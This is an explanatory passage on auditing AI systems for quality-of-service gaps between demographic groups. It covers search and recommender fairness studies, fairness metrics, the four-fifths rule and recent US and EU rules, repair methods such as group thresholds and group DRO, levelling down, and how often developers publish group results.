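The second method predicts each signal from the difficulty of the query, with a separate starting level and slope for every combination of age, gender and topic. To estimate difficulty, the researchers ranked the queries within each demographic group by estimated satisfaction, then averaged each query's rank across groups so that no group's behaviour dominated the estimate. The method uses a much wider range of queries, but researchers can't tell from it whether two people who typed the same words wanted the same thing.

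For the third method, the researchers took two people from different groups who had made the same query and judged which was more satisfied. If only one had rephrased the query, they judged the other to be more satisfied. Otherwise they looked for differences too large for age or gender to explain, using a threshold of 2.5 times the largest demographic effect in their model. For every pair of age groups, the older person had a close to 50% chance of being the more satisfied one.

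None of the methods found a difference between men and women. The researchers then applied the third method to a week of 2011 data from a leading competitor, and again found that older people seemed slightly more satisfied. Since two independently built search engines showed the same pattern, the researchers suspected that it came from age differences in behavior. Older people may read more slowly, for example, and so stay longer on a useless page. But that explanation fits the competitor's result less well, because the only signal in that data was the number of clicks.

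### The film and music studies

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) asked the same question about recommenders. They used film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens and listening records from the music service Last.fm. The MovieLens data contain about a million ratings by 6,040 people who joined in 2000. Researchers still rely on this release because later ones leave out age and gender.

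Ekstrand and Pera's pilot study had used the same two sources and four standard algorithms. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another recommends items similar to those a person already likes, and a third recommends what people with similar tastes like. The fourth, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each person and each item, then combines the two lists to predict how much the person will like the item. Several of the four were moderately more accurate for the largest demographic groups.

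The full study found a gap between men and women in the film data and between age groups in the music data. It considered three possible explanations:

- **Group size.** An algorithm learns more from a large group. But the gaps followed group size only in some cases, so being in a minority doesn't always mean getting worse recommendations.
- **Profile length.** People who have rated more films are easier to predict for, so a group that rates more will tend to score higher.
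- **Popular taste.** Recommenders favour popular items, which helps people who like what most others like. Ekstrand and colleagues found that this interacts with demographic differences in a complex and probably harmful way.

Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the study with a different form of matrix factorisation. They hid 20% of each test user's items and compared average NDCG across groups. This time NDCG differed significantly by both age and gender in both datasets. Men got better recommendations than women. When the researchers divided Last.fm users into age bands of equal size, quality fell steadily with age. As a check, they grouped people by the last digit of their user ID and found no differences.

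Some of these findings depend on the metric used. The gender gap in the music data was significant for NDCG but not for mean reciprocal rank. The study also excluded anyone who had played 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of Last.fm users, so it doesn't measure how well the recommender works for the least active users.

Neophytou and colleagues then trained a model to predict each person's NDCG from their demographics, how much they used the service and how popular their choices were. Usage was the best predictor, followed by popularity of taste, then the demographic characteristics. Usage also differed between groups. On Last.fm, 9% of users aged 34 or over were in the highest of seven usage bands, compared with 17% of those aged 18 or under. The figures were 11% for women and 16% for men.

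Even when differences in usage explain a gap, the recommender may be at fault, because poor recommendations can lead some people to use a service less, as Neophytou and colleagues point out. The recommender then has less data about them and serves them even worse. If an auditor reweights the groups to have the same usage, as one would for a difference in case mix, part of this harm disappears from the results. The auditor should therefore report the gap both with and without the adjustment.

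In the film data, people who liked popular films got better recommendations. In the music data, people with very mainstream or very unusual tastes got better recommendations than those in between. Neophytou and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a music service can score well by recommending artists the person already plays, whereas a film recommender must find something new.

### What clicks and ratings leave out

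A recommender's test set has only clicks, plays and ratings, whereas the lesion tool's has a diagnosis for every patient. People can't click on something they have never seen. Suppose a job site has rarely shown women high-paying vacancies. Women's records will contain few clicks on such jobs, so a new recommender that also rarely shows them to women will score well. The problem resembles the skewed label in the healthcare software that predicted costs instead of illness.

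Offline tests also treat unseen items as irrelevant, although some may be excellent recommendations. This can create a gap where there is none. Suppose every user gets ten suggestions and would enjoy five of them. If the hidden data include 80% of the items that people in group A would enjoy, but only 40% for group B, the measured precision will be:

group A: 5 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 40%

group B: 5 × 0.4 ÷ 10 = 20%

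Popular items make this worse. More people have come across them, so they appear more often among the hidden items, and a recommender that suggests popular items to everyone scores well for people with mainstream tastes. Ekstrand and Pera repeated their pilot with test data chosen to reduce this advantage. Several small groups, particularly age groups, then had much higher scores than the large ones. The choice of test data can therefore change which groups seem badly served, and Ekstrand and Pera could not say which version better reflected people's actual experience.

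A recommender's preference for popular items can also affect groups differently. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, 2021) tested seven algorithms on Last.fm data and found that most intensified the popularity bias for female users. Algorithms that exaggerated popularity less did not necessarily have lower NDCG, so developers may be able to reduce this bias without losing accuracy.

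Satisfaction signals can mean different things in different groups. If younger people take 20 seconds to reject a useless page and older people take 40, a rule that counts any visit over 30 seconds as a success will count older people's failures as successes.

People who get poor service may also stop using it for anything difficult. Neophytou and colleagues, who credit the point to Mehrotra and colleagues, note that this can give the least satisfied people the highest scores. For example:

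| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy searches | 50, of which 95% succeed | 50, of which 95% succeed |
| Hard searches | 50, of which 70% succeed | 6, of which 50% succeed |
| Overall success | 82.5% | 90.2% |

The search engine serves group B worse on hard searches and no better on easy ones, but B's overall figure is higher because its members have mostly given up on hard searches.

Asking people directly avoids several of these problems. An auditor could recruit people from each group, show them a mix of recommended and randomly chosen items, and ask how much they like or want each one. Mehrotra and colleagues hoped for measures that don't need this feedback, which is expensive to collect. That makes sense for a service that monitors millions of searches. An occasional audit needs far fewer answers, and those answers can show whether clicks reflect satisfaction reasonably well in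 every group.

### Equal groups with unequal members

A small gap between groups doesn't mean that everyone gets similar service. If two people in one group score 1 and 0, and two in another both score 0.5, the group averages are equal. In *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), the researchers measured how large this effect is in practice. They used the common form of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal scores towards 1. These are their results for one recommender, built on the language model GLM-4-9B, with groups formed by combining three characteristics such as gender, age and occupation:

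| Data | Groups | Average NDCG | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 12 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Music | 29 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Jobs | 36 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The film recommender seems fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. Most of the inequality between individuals comes from whether any of a person's hidden films appeared in their list of ten, which depends partly on luck and on which films the researchers hid. Only 38% of people had at least one there, so 62% scored zero, and the Gini between individuals would have been 0.62 even if everyone else had scored the same. An auditor would need to test each person several times to know who consistently gets poor service.

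Inequality between groups also grew as the researchers combined more characteristics, though chance probably accounts for some of the growth.

Individual measures need no demographic labels, but they can't reliably replace group measures. By the Gini coefficient, the same recommender was the most equal for both groups and individuals in each dataset, but no individual measure consistently ranked all the recommenders in the same order as a group measure.

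Another objection to individual measures is that they expect the same score for people who are very different. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a measure called Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), which gives more weight to differences between similar people:

PUF = average over all pairs of users of (similarity × difference in score)

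Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far two people's past choices overlap. Suppose Ann and Ben have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 with Cat. If Ann scores 1, Ben 0.5 and Cat 0, then:

PUF = (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.20

If Ben and Cat swap scores, PUF rises to 0.33, because two very similar people now get very different service. The Gini coefficient does not change.

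PUF has two weaknesses for a quality-of-service audit. First, a recommender that is useless to everyone gets a perfect PUF of zero. In tests on short videos, a recommender with an average NDCG of 0.009 got a fairer PUF score than one with an average of 0.038. Second, someone with unusual tastes has a low similarity to everyone else, so bad service to that person hardly affects the score. People with unusual tastes are among those whom recommenders are most likely to fail, so an auditor should not use PUF as the main test, although the researchers argue that dissimilar people can't expect similar treatment.

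Many other fairness measures have technical flaws. According to Rampisela's thesis, researchers often adopt a measure without knowing its range, which results would get the best or worst score, or whether it can fail because of division by zero. On the film data in the 2025 study, for example, a measure called generalised cross entropy gave one recommender a score of 0.03 and another 660, although the gaps between their best-served and worst-served groups were 0.19 and 0.29. A reader who saw only the scores would think the second recommender was thousands of times less fair.

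### Recommenders built on language models

The same 2025 study is also an audit of language models as recommenders. The researchers gave four small open models, released between July and November 2024, up to ten items from a person's history and up to ten examples of good recommendations, and asked for new ones. They did this once without personal details and once with three sensitive characteristics in the prompt. These are the average NDCG scores:

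| Model | Films, without details | Films, with details | Music, without details | Music, with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.462 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.406 | 0.415 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.310 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.207 | 0.221 | 0.241 | 0.198 |

Rampisela and colleagues conclude that the details generally made little difference, except for Ministral on music. Qwen's score on music fell less than Ministral's, but the test included more than 16,000 people, so this fall is also too large to be chance. Adding the details reduced the gap between Qwen's best-served and worst-served groups from 0.53 to 0.33, but its Gini coefficient between groups rose from 0.26 to 0.30 because the average score fell. Qwen clearly became less useful, and whether it became fairer depends on the measure.

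The job results provide almost no evidence about fairness. Without personal details, GLM-4-9B produced a hit for 5.4% of 523 people, or about 28 people spread over 36 groups, some with only one member. An auditor needs a recommender that works for a reasonable number of people before comparing groups.

### What recommender libraries compute

*LensKit for Python* (Ekstrand, 2018) describes one of the main open-source packages for recommender experiments. LensKit dates from 2010 and supplied the algorithms for the 2017 and 2018 studies. It can train recommenders, produce lists and compute scores such as NDCG, but users increasingly have to compare groups themselves. According to LensKit's *2026 Releases* notes, the package is phasing out its automatic analysis tool, RunAnalysis. The replacement, MeasurementCollector, gathers the scores and leaves users to summarise them in software of their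 choice.

Rampisela and colleagues used RecBole, another library with a similar role, to build and tune the seven recommenders in their 2026 study. They also published their own code for PUF.

With either library, an auditor can save one score per person and join the scores to a table of group labels. This code does so for the six people in the earlier example:

```python
import pandas as pd

scores = pd.DataFrame({"user": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6],
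                       "ndcg": [1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0]})
groups = pd.DataFrame({"user": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6],
                       "group": ["A", "A", "A", "A", "B", "B"]})

table = scores.merge(groups, on="user", how="left")
by_group = table.groupby("group", dropna=False)["ndcg"].agg(["mean", "count"])

table["ndcg"].mean()      # 0.583: each person counts equally
by_group["mean"].mean()   # 0.5: each group counts equally
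```

Before joining the tables, the auditor should add a score of zero for anyone who received no recommendations, because the library's output may omit them. A general fairness toolkit can then be used to analyze the joined table, for example to compute confidence intervals by resampling people.

`dropna=False` keeps people without a group label as a separate group. In the Last.fm data, 20% of people gave no age, and they used the service less than most of those who did. By default, pandas leaves them out of the group results without a warning.

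## Setting a pass mark, repairing a gap and reporting it

Before a clinic can use a measured gap to judge whether to use the lesion tool, someone has to decide how well the tool must work for every group, and how much worse it may work for group B than for group A. Many people borrow the figure 0.8 from a rule that US regulators wrote for hiring.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help employers check whether a test or interview screens out one group. If a race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, regulators generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below 0.8, so a regulator would look more closely.

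The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, which could easily be due to chance. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.84, although chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The guidelines allow for both situations, but people who quote the rule usually omit this.

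Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that the rule was only ever a rule of thumb for agencies with limited resources. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Even if the difference is significant, the employer can still argue that the procedure serves a business need, and the parties may dispute whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

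According to Watkins and colleagues, a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and other computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a definition, under which a dataset had "disparate impact" if the ratio was 0.8 or less. The definition covered any yes-or-no decision, not only hiring, and compared a group with the majority instead of with the group that had the highest rate. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed in 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. Fairlearn did not, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn and took one from AIF360.

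Aequitas went further and applied its range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates. (One formula in the 2022 paper gives the upper limit as 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), which would be 5. It should be 1 ÷ 0.8.) The results can be absurd:

| Measure | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Ratio | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 80% | 0.81 | Pass |
| False positive rate | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.50 | Fail |

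The first system misses 20 times as many cases in one group as in the other, while the second wrongly flags one extra person in 100,000. The lesion tool passes the original test, which compares selection rates, with a ratio of 0.9, even though it misses a larger share of group B's cancers. Regulators chose 0.8 for one setting, and there is no reason to think it marks the limit of acceptable error in medicine or any other setting.

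### What current rules require

The EU AI Act sets no maximum gap. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to describe in the instructions for use, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to state the system's accuracy for those groups. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Act's rules on sensitive data determine which group labels a provider may use to measure performance.

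New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen candidates. An independent auditor must examine the software within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary. The city's rules require each group's selection rate, or the share of the group scoring above the median, and the ratio of each group's rate to the highest rate. They don't require error rates, so an audit can miss a large disparity in them. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are qualified, and the software selects all 20 qualified men but only ten qualified women, along with ten unqualified women. The ratio is 1.0 because the software selects 20 people of each sex, but it rejects half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

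The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, covers how to estimate and report performance differences between demographic groups in biometric systems such as face recognition. It makes tests easier to compare, but a buyer still has to choose a measure and a limit, and the choice of summary measure can change which product appears fairer.

In the US, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. As adopted, it also requires healthcare organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A lesion tool that works only from photographs has no such input, so a hospital that only searched for those inputs would never test it, even though the general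 prohibition would still apply.

On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

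The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to withdraw the guidelines themselves. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the commission projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but had not yet issued it. Mondaq notes that the guidelines were still in the federal code after the June opinion.

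The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing cases based on disparate impact, as Appel (2026) reported in August in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

These decisions change what federal agencies enforce, but they don't repeal the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. She is defending an approach she helped to apply, but her legal point is sound because a Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts. Little has changed for audits of error rates outside hiring, because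 the four-fifths rule never applied to them.

### Choosing a pass mark

A better starting point is what would happen without the system. If dermatologists at group B's clinics catch 85% of cancers, a tool that replaces them and catches 75% makes those patients worse off, however well it works for group A. If the patients would otherwise see nobody, 75% may be a large improvement, although the clinic should still try to raise that rate.

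The pass mark should include a minimum level for every group, a limit on the opposite error and a rule for uncertainty. For the lesion tool, a clinic might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and a false positive rate of at most 15% in each group. The tool passes for a group if both 95% confidence intervals are entirely within these limits, fails if either is entirely outside its limit, and is otherwise unresolved. A gap of more than five percentage points between groups would require an investigation but would not fail the tool.

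Both groups meet the limit on false positives. Group A also passes on sensitivity, with an interval of 82% to 95%, but B's interval of 53% to 89% is too wide to show whether it passes. If the tool caught 63 of 70 cancers in a larger sample from B, the interval would start at 81% and B would pass too. In the meantime, the clinic could have a dermatologist check everyone in B whom the tool clears. Refusing to use the tool for B would avoid its mistakes but also deny those patients any benefit from it.

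The wording of a pass mark matters as much as the number. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that analyses mixed DNA samples for criminal cases. All five could be read as complying with the relevant US standard, but none set limits on when to use the software, which was one of the standard's goals. Because the standard used terms such as "address" and "consider", laboratories could comply with little or no testing. The paper also cites research on New York's hiring law, which lets companies decide whether it covers their software. A pass mark should therefore name the measure, the groups, the minimum number of relevant cases and what happens if the system fails, and the team should set all of these before it sees the results.

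### More or better data

The best repair depends on the cause. If the learning curve for group B is still falling, the developer should collect more cases from B, particularly of the kind the tool gets wrong. For the lesion tool, that means cancers photographed with phones, because healthy skin and specialist photographs would add little information about its worst errors. If poor equipment or wrong labels cause the gap, the developer should fix those first.

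The new data must not include people from the test set. If the same patient's photographs appear in both, the tool may recognise that patient's skin or the clinic's lighting, and the audit will show an improvement that new patients don't get.

Improving the data is the most attractive repair in principle because it can help one group without making the system worse for another, but it is slow and expensive.

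### A separate threshold for each group

If the tool ranks group B's lesions reasonably well but gives them lower scores, a lower threshold for B will catch more cancers without any retraining. The steps are:

1. Set aside cases that the developer did not use for training, with group labels.
2. Sort each group's cases by score. For every possible threshold, count the ill and healthy people above it.
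3. For each group, choose the threshold that reaches the required sensitivity with the fewest false alarms.
4. Measure the result on a third set of cases, which played no part in training or in choosing the threshold.

Suppose that with a lower threshold for B, the system catches 18 of the 20 cancers instead of 15, and wrongly flags 12 healthy people instead of 5. B's sensitivity rises from 75% to 90% and its false positive rate from 6.25% to 15%. Three more people get treatment for cancer, and seven more have a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, B's average loss falls from 0.55 to 0.32.

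The estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for 18 out of 20 is 70% to 97%. The search also becomes slow with many groups, because the software has to try every combination of thresholds. In a test by Delaney and colleagues, OxonFair's search took 0.07 seconds for three groups, 0.79 seconds for four and 43 seconds for five.

Thresholds by group may also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act prohibits using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law is less settled in medicine, so a clinic would need legal advice. Setting thresholds by camera avoids the problem and, for the lesion tool, comes closer to the cause of the gap.

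### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a model can do well by fitting the largest group. Reweighting makes cases from smaller groups count for more:

weight of each case = total cases ÷ (number of groups × cases in its group)

If the training set had 900 people from A and 100 from B, each person from A would have a weight of 0.56 and each person from B a weight of 5, giving the two groups equal influence. But the developer would still have only 100 people from B, and the model could learn peculiarities of those 100 as if they were general patterns.

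Minimax training directly targets the group with the highest loss. If *L*_g(*θ*) is the average loss in group *g* for a model with settings *θ*, the objective is:

min over *θ* of [max over *g* of *L*_g(*θ*)]

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, is a common way to pursue this objective in neural networks. It adjusts the weights during training:

1. Give every group an equal weight, *q*_g.
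2. Compute the average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(*η* × *L*_g), where *η* controls the speed of adjustment, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and return to step 2.

The lesion tool's losses are 0.19 for A and 0.55 for B. With *η* set to 1, the first adjustment changes the weights from 0.50 each to 0.41 for A and 0.59 for B. If B continues to do worse, its weight keeps growing.

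The minimax objective depends only on the average loss of the worst-off group. Suppose a new model reduces B's average loss from 0.55 to 0.50 but raises A's from 0.19 to 0.40. Minimax training would select the new model, although the total loss rises by 189 among the 900 people in A and falls by only 5 among the 100 in B. A developer who uses this method should also limit how much any other group's loss may rise.

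### Separate models and human review

A developer can also train a separate model for each group. This helps when the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups and there are enough data from each. Otherwise, the smaller group's model will probably be worse than a shared one because it can't learn from the other groups' cases. A compromise is to train a shared model on all the data and then continue training a copy on B's cases. The developer should keep the copy only if it does better than the shared model on cases from B that weren't used to train either. Using separate models requires knowing each person's group, so it raises the same legal questions as using separate thresholds.

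The remaining option is to hand difficult cases to a person. Systems often do this when their confidence is low, but a model can be highly confident in wrong answers about a group that was rare in its training data. If the lesion tool gave everyone it cleared a score of 1%, as in the earlier calibration example, no confidence cutoff could separate the five people in B with missed cancers from the 75 healthy people it cleared.

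A rule based on the known cause would work better. In phone photographs, the tool misses four of the ten cancers in B and three in A. Suppose a dermatologist reviews every phone photograph that the tool clears, and finds three of the four missed cancers in B and two of the three in A. Sensitivity rises from 75% to 90% in B and from 90% to 92% in A. The clinic should also measure the dermatologist's errors by group and check how long each group waits for a review.

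### Whether the gains last

Repairs often look better on the data used to make them than on new data. Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with a method in Fairlearn that retrains a model repeatedly, changing the weights of cases until the groups' results are close enough. They used census records to predict income and hospital records of heart attack patients. These are the gaps in sensitivity, in percentage points:

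| Model and data | Fairlearn, training data | Fairlearn, test data | OxonFair, validation data | OxonFair, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, incomes | 0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Random forest, incomes | 0 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| XGBoost, heart attacks | 0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The models had memorised the training data, so they made no errors there and Fairlearn's method had nothing to correct. OxonFair sets thresholds on data held back from training, where the models still make errors. Its gaps were smaller on test data, with equal accuracy on incomes and slightly lower accuracy on heart attacks (87% against 89%). OxonFair's developers ran this comparison with the models' default settings, which favoured their tool. If they had restricted the models to prevent memorisation, Fairlearn's method would have had some errors to correct.

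The same weakness affects reweighting and group DRO in large neural networks, whose training error often falls to zero. Delaney and colleagues cite a medical imaging benchmark in which the leading methods of this kind did not significantly improve on ordinary training. In the 2026 chest X-ray study, retraining raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases by only about three points, a gain that chance could explain.

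Testing a repair at a different hospital is more demanding than testing it on new patients from the same one. Suppose B's new threshold gives a sensitivity of 95% with specialist cameras and 85% with phones. At the original clinics, where half of B's cancers are photographed with each type of camera, the average is 90%. At a clinic that has only phones, it is 85%, and nobody there would know this from the original audit. Before relying on a repair elsewhere, the developer should test it at another site without adjusting anything, then repeat the test when the cameras, patients or software change.

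### Levelling down

An equality requirement can make things worse. The lesion tool could close its gap by clearing one in six of the people it now flags in group A, chosen at random. A's miss rate would rise from 10% to 25%, the same as B's. The table compares this with the lower threshold for B:

| | Now | Levelled down | Lower threshold for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed in A, of 90 | 9 | 22 or 23 | 9 |
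| Cancers missed in B, of 20 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Gap in sensitivity | 15 points | None | None |
| Cancers missed in total | 14 | 27 or 28 | 11 |

Levelling down misses 13 or 14 more cancers in A and helps nobody in B. A toolkit that reported only the gap would still give the last two columns the same score.

Some repair methods randomise answers because this lets them hit a target rate exactly, but it can hurt the group it is meant to help. To raise B's sensitivity to 90% by random flagging, the tool would have to flag 60% of the people in B whom it now clears. It would catch three more cancers and send 45 more healthy people for biopsies, compared with seven under the lower threshold. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives a general explanation based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.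 Equal error rates may be a sign that people are getting fair treatment, but an algorithm that optimises for them can equalise the rates without treating people fairly.

Something similar happened with Meta's advertising system. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to reduce differences between the people eligible to see housing advertisements and those who actually saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the repair with real advertisements. The differences shrank by the settlement's measure, but advertisers' costs rose, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement had no condition to prevent this. The case concerns who receives an opportunity rather than how well a service works, but an error-rate target with no minimum level of performance can also be met while the service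 gets worse.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, three of the researchers behind OxonFair, argued against levelling down in 2023. They said that researchers had come to treat fairness as equality between groups by default, without doing the measurement and analysis needed to justify making anyone worse off. They proposed "levelling up" instead, which means deciding the most harm any group should have to bear and requiring the system to stay within that limit for every group. OxonFair can enforce this, for example by requiring a sensitivity above a chosen level in every group.

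The first of two main replies is that institutions have a duty to treat people equally, even when doing so makes no one better off. A court that jails innocent people from one group more often than another may wrong that group's members even if equal treatment would not reduce their own risk. This reply has some force where the state punishes people, but much less in cancer screening, where patients in group B have no evident interest in more deaths in group A.

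The other reply is that one group sometimes has to lose for another to gain. *Resource-constrained Fairness* separates this unavoidable loss from the needless levelling down that repair methods cause. Suppose the clinics can perform only 182 biopsies, the number of people the tool now flags. Using the lower threshold for B would flag ten more people there, so ten fewer could be flagged in A. If the ten lowest-scoring people flagged in A included one with cancer, A would lose one detected cancer and B would gain three, reducing total missed cancers from 14 to 12. That trade-off is defensible, but clearing people in A and leaving their biopsy places empty is not.

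The auditor should report each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after any repair, with the number of people affected. If one group's results got worse, the developer should explain who gained and why no available alternative would have avoided the decline.

### What a reader of an audit needs

A reader should be able to check the auditor's conclusion and compute a different measure if they disagree with the choice. For the lesion tool, the central result fits in two sentences. The tool caught 81 of 90 cancers in group A (90%, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%) and 15 of 20 in group B (75%, interval 53% to 89%). It wrongly flagged 81 of 810 healthy people in A and 5 of 80 in B. The report should also give:

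- the version of the system, its threshold and the date of the test
- where the test cases came from, and which people or conditions are missing
- who assigned the group labels and the correct answers, and how often checks found them wrong
- how many cases produced no result in each group
- every group the auditor compared, including those with too few cases for a verdict
- the pass mark, and evidence that the team chose it before seeing the results
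- any repair, with each group's results before and after
- who paid for the audit, and whether the developer could change or withhold the findings
- what users should do differently because of the results, and when the next test is due

Very small counts can identify people, so the auditor may have to hide some counts. The auditor should state which groups this affects, because otherwise readers can't tell them apart from groups that nobody tested.

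### How often developers publish group results

Few developers of large AI models publish anything close to this. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. The researchers scored each report's detail on several topics, including performance differences between groups. A report scored 0 for nothing on the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results that a reader could properly understand.

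The average for group performance was 0.79, 0.55 and 0.82 in the first three quarters of 2025, so a typical report had less than a vague mention. Averages for earlier years were similar, which suggests that reporting has neither improved nor collapsed. Developers differed widely:

| Developer | Average detail on group performance, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| BigScience | 2.33 |
| Cohere | 2.0 |
| Google | 1.33 |
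| OpenAI | 1.18 |
| Meta | 0.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.67 |
| Ai2, AI21 Labs, Hugging Face, Z.ai | 0 |

These scores measure only what developers disclose. A developer with a high score may have a model with large gaps, and one with a score of zero may have run tests and kept the results private. The scores also don't cover models released in 2026.

Outside evaluators averaged 2.64 across all the topics, against 0.77 for developers. The comparison is uneven because Reuel and colleagues found the outside work by searching for evaluations, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Almost any source they found that way would contain results, whereas many of the developers' reports they sampled had none.

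Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of model developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, and that performance gaps carry less of that risk. The low share of approved medical devices with results by race or age suggests a similar problem in that field.

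US companies must tell investors about risks that could matter to them, including risks from AI, but their financial reports often omit these risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. For discrimination and several other risks, the share was between 55% and 64%. Of 82 discrimination incidents at companies that had not disclosed that risk beforehand, only one led the company to add it.

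Disclosure has become more common. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But Allmendinger and colleagues counted even a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure, and a patient or buyer can't learn from such a sentence how often a product fails for a particular group. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to authorities, but not to the public.

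Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. A hospital choosing a lesion tool could require in the contract that the seller report results for each group, with the underlying counts, and that the hospital may test the tool on its own patients and publish what it finds. Sales would then depend on disclosure, and sales are one of the few incentives that the interviewed developers said they respond to.
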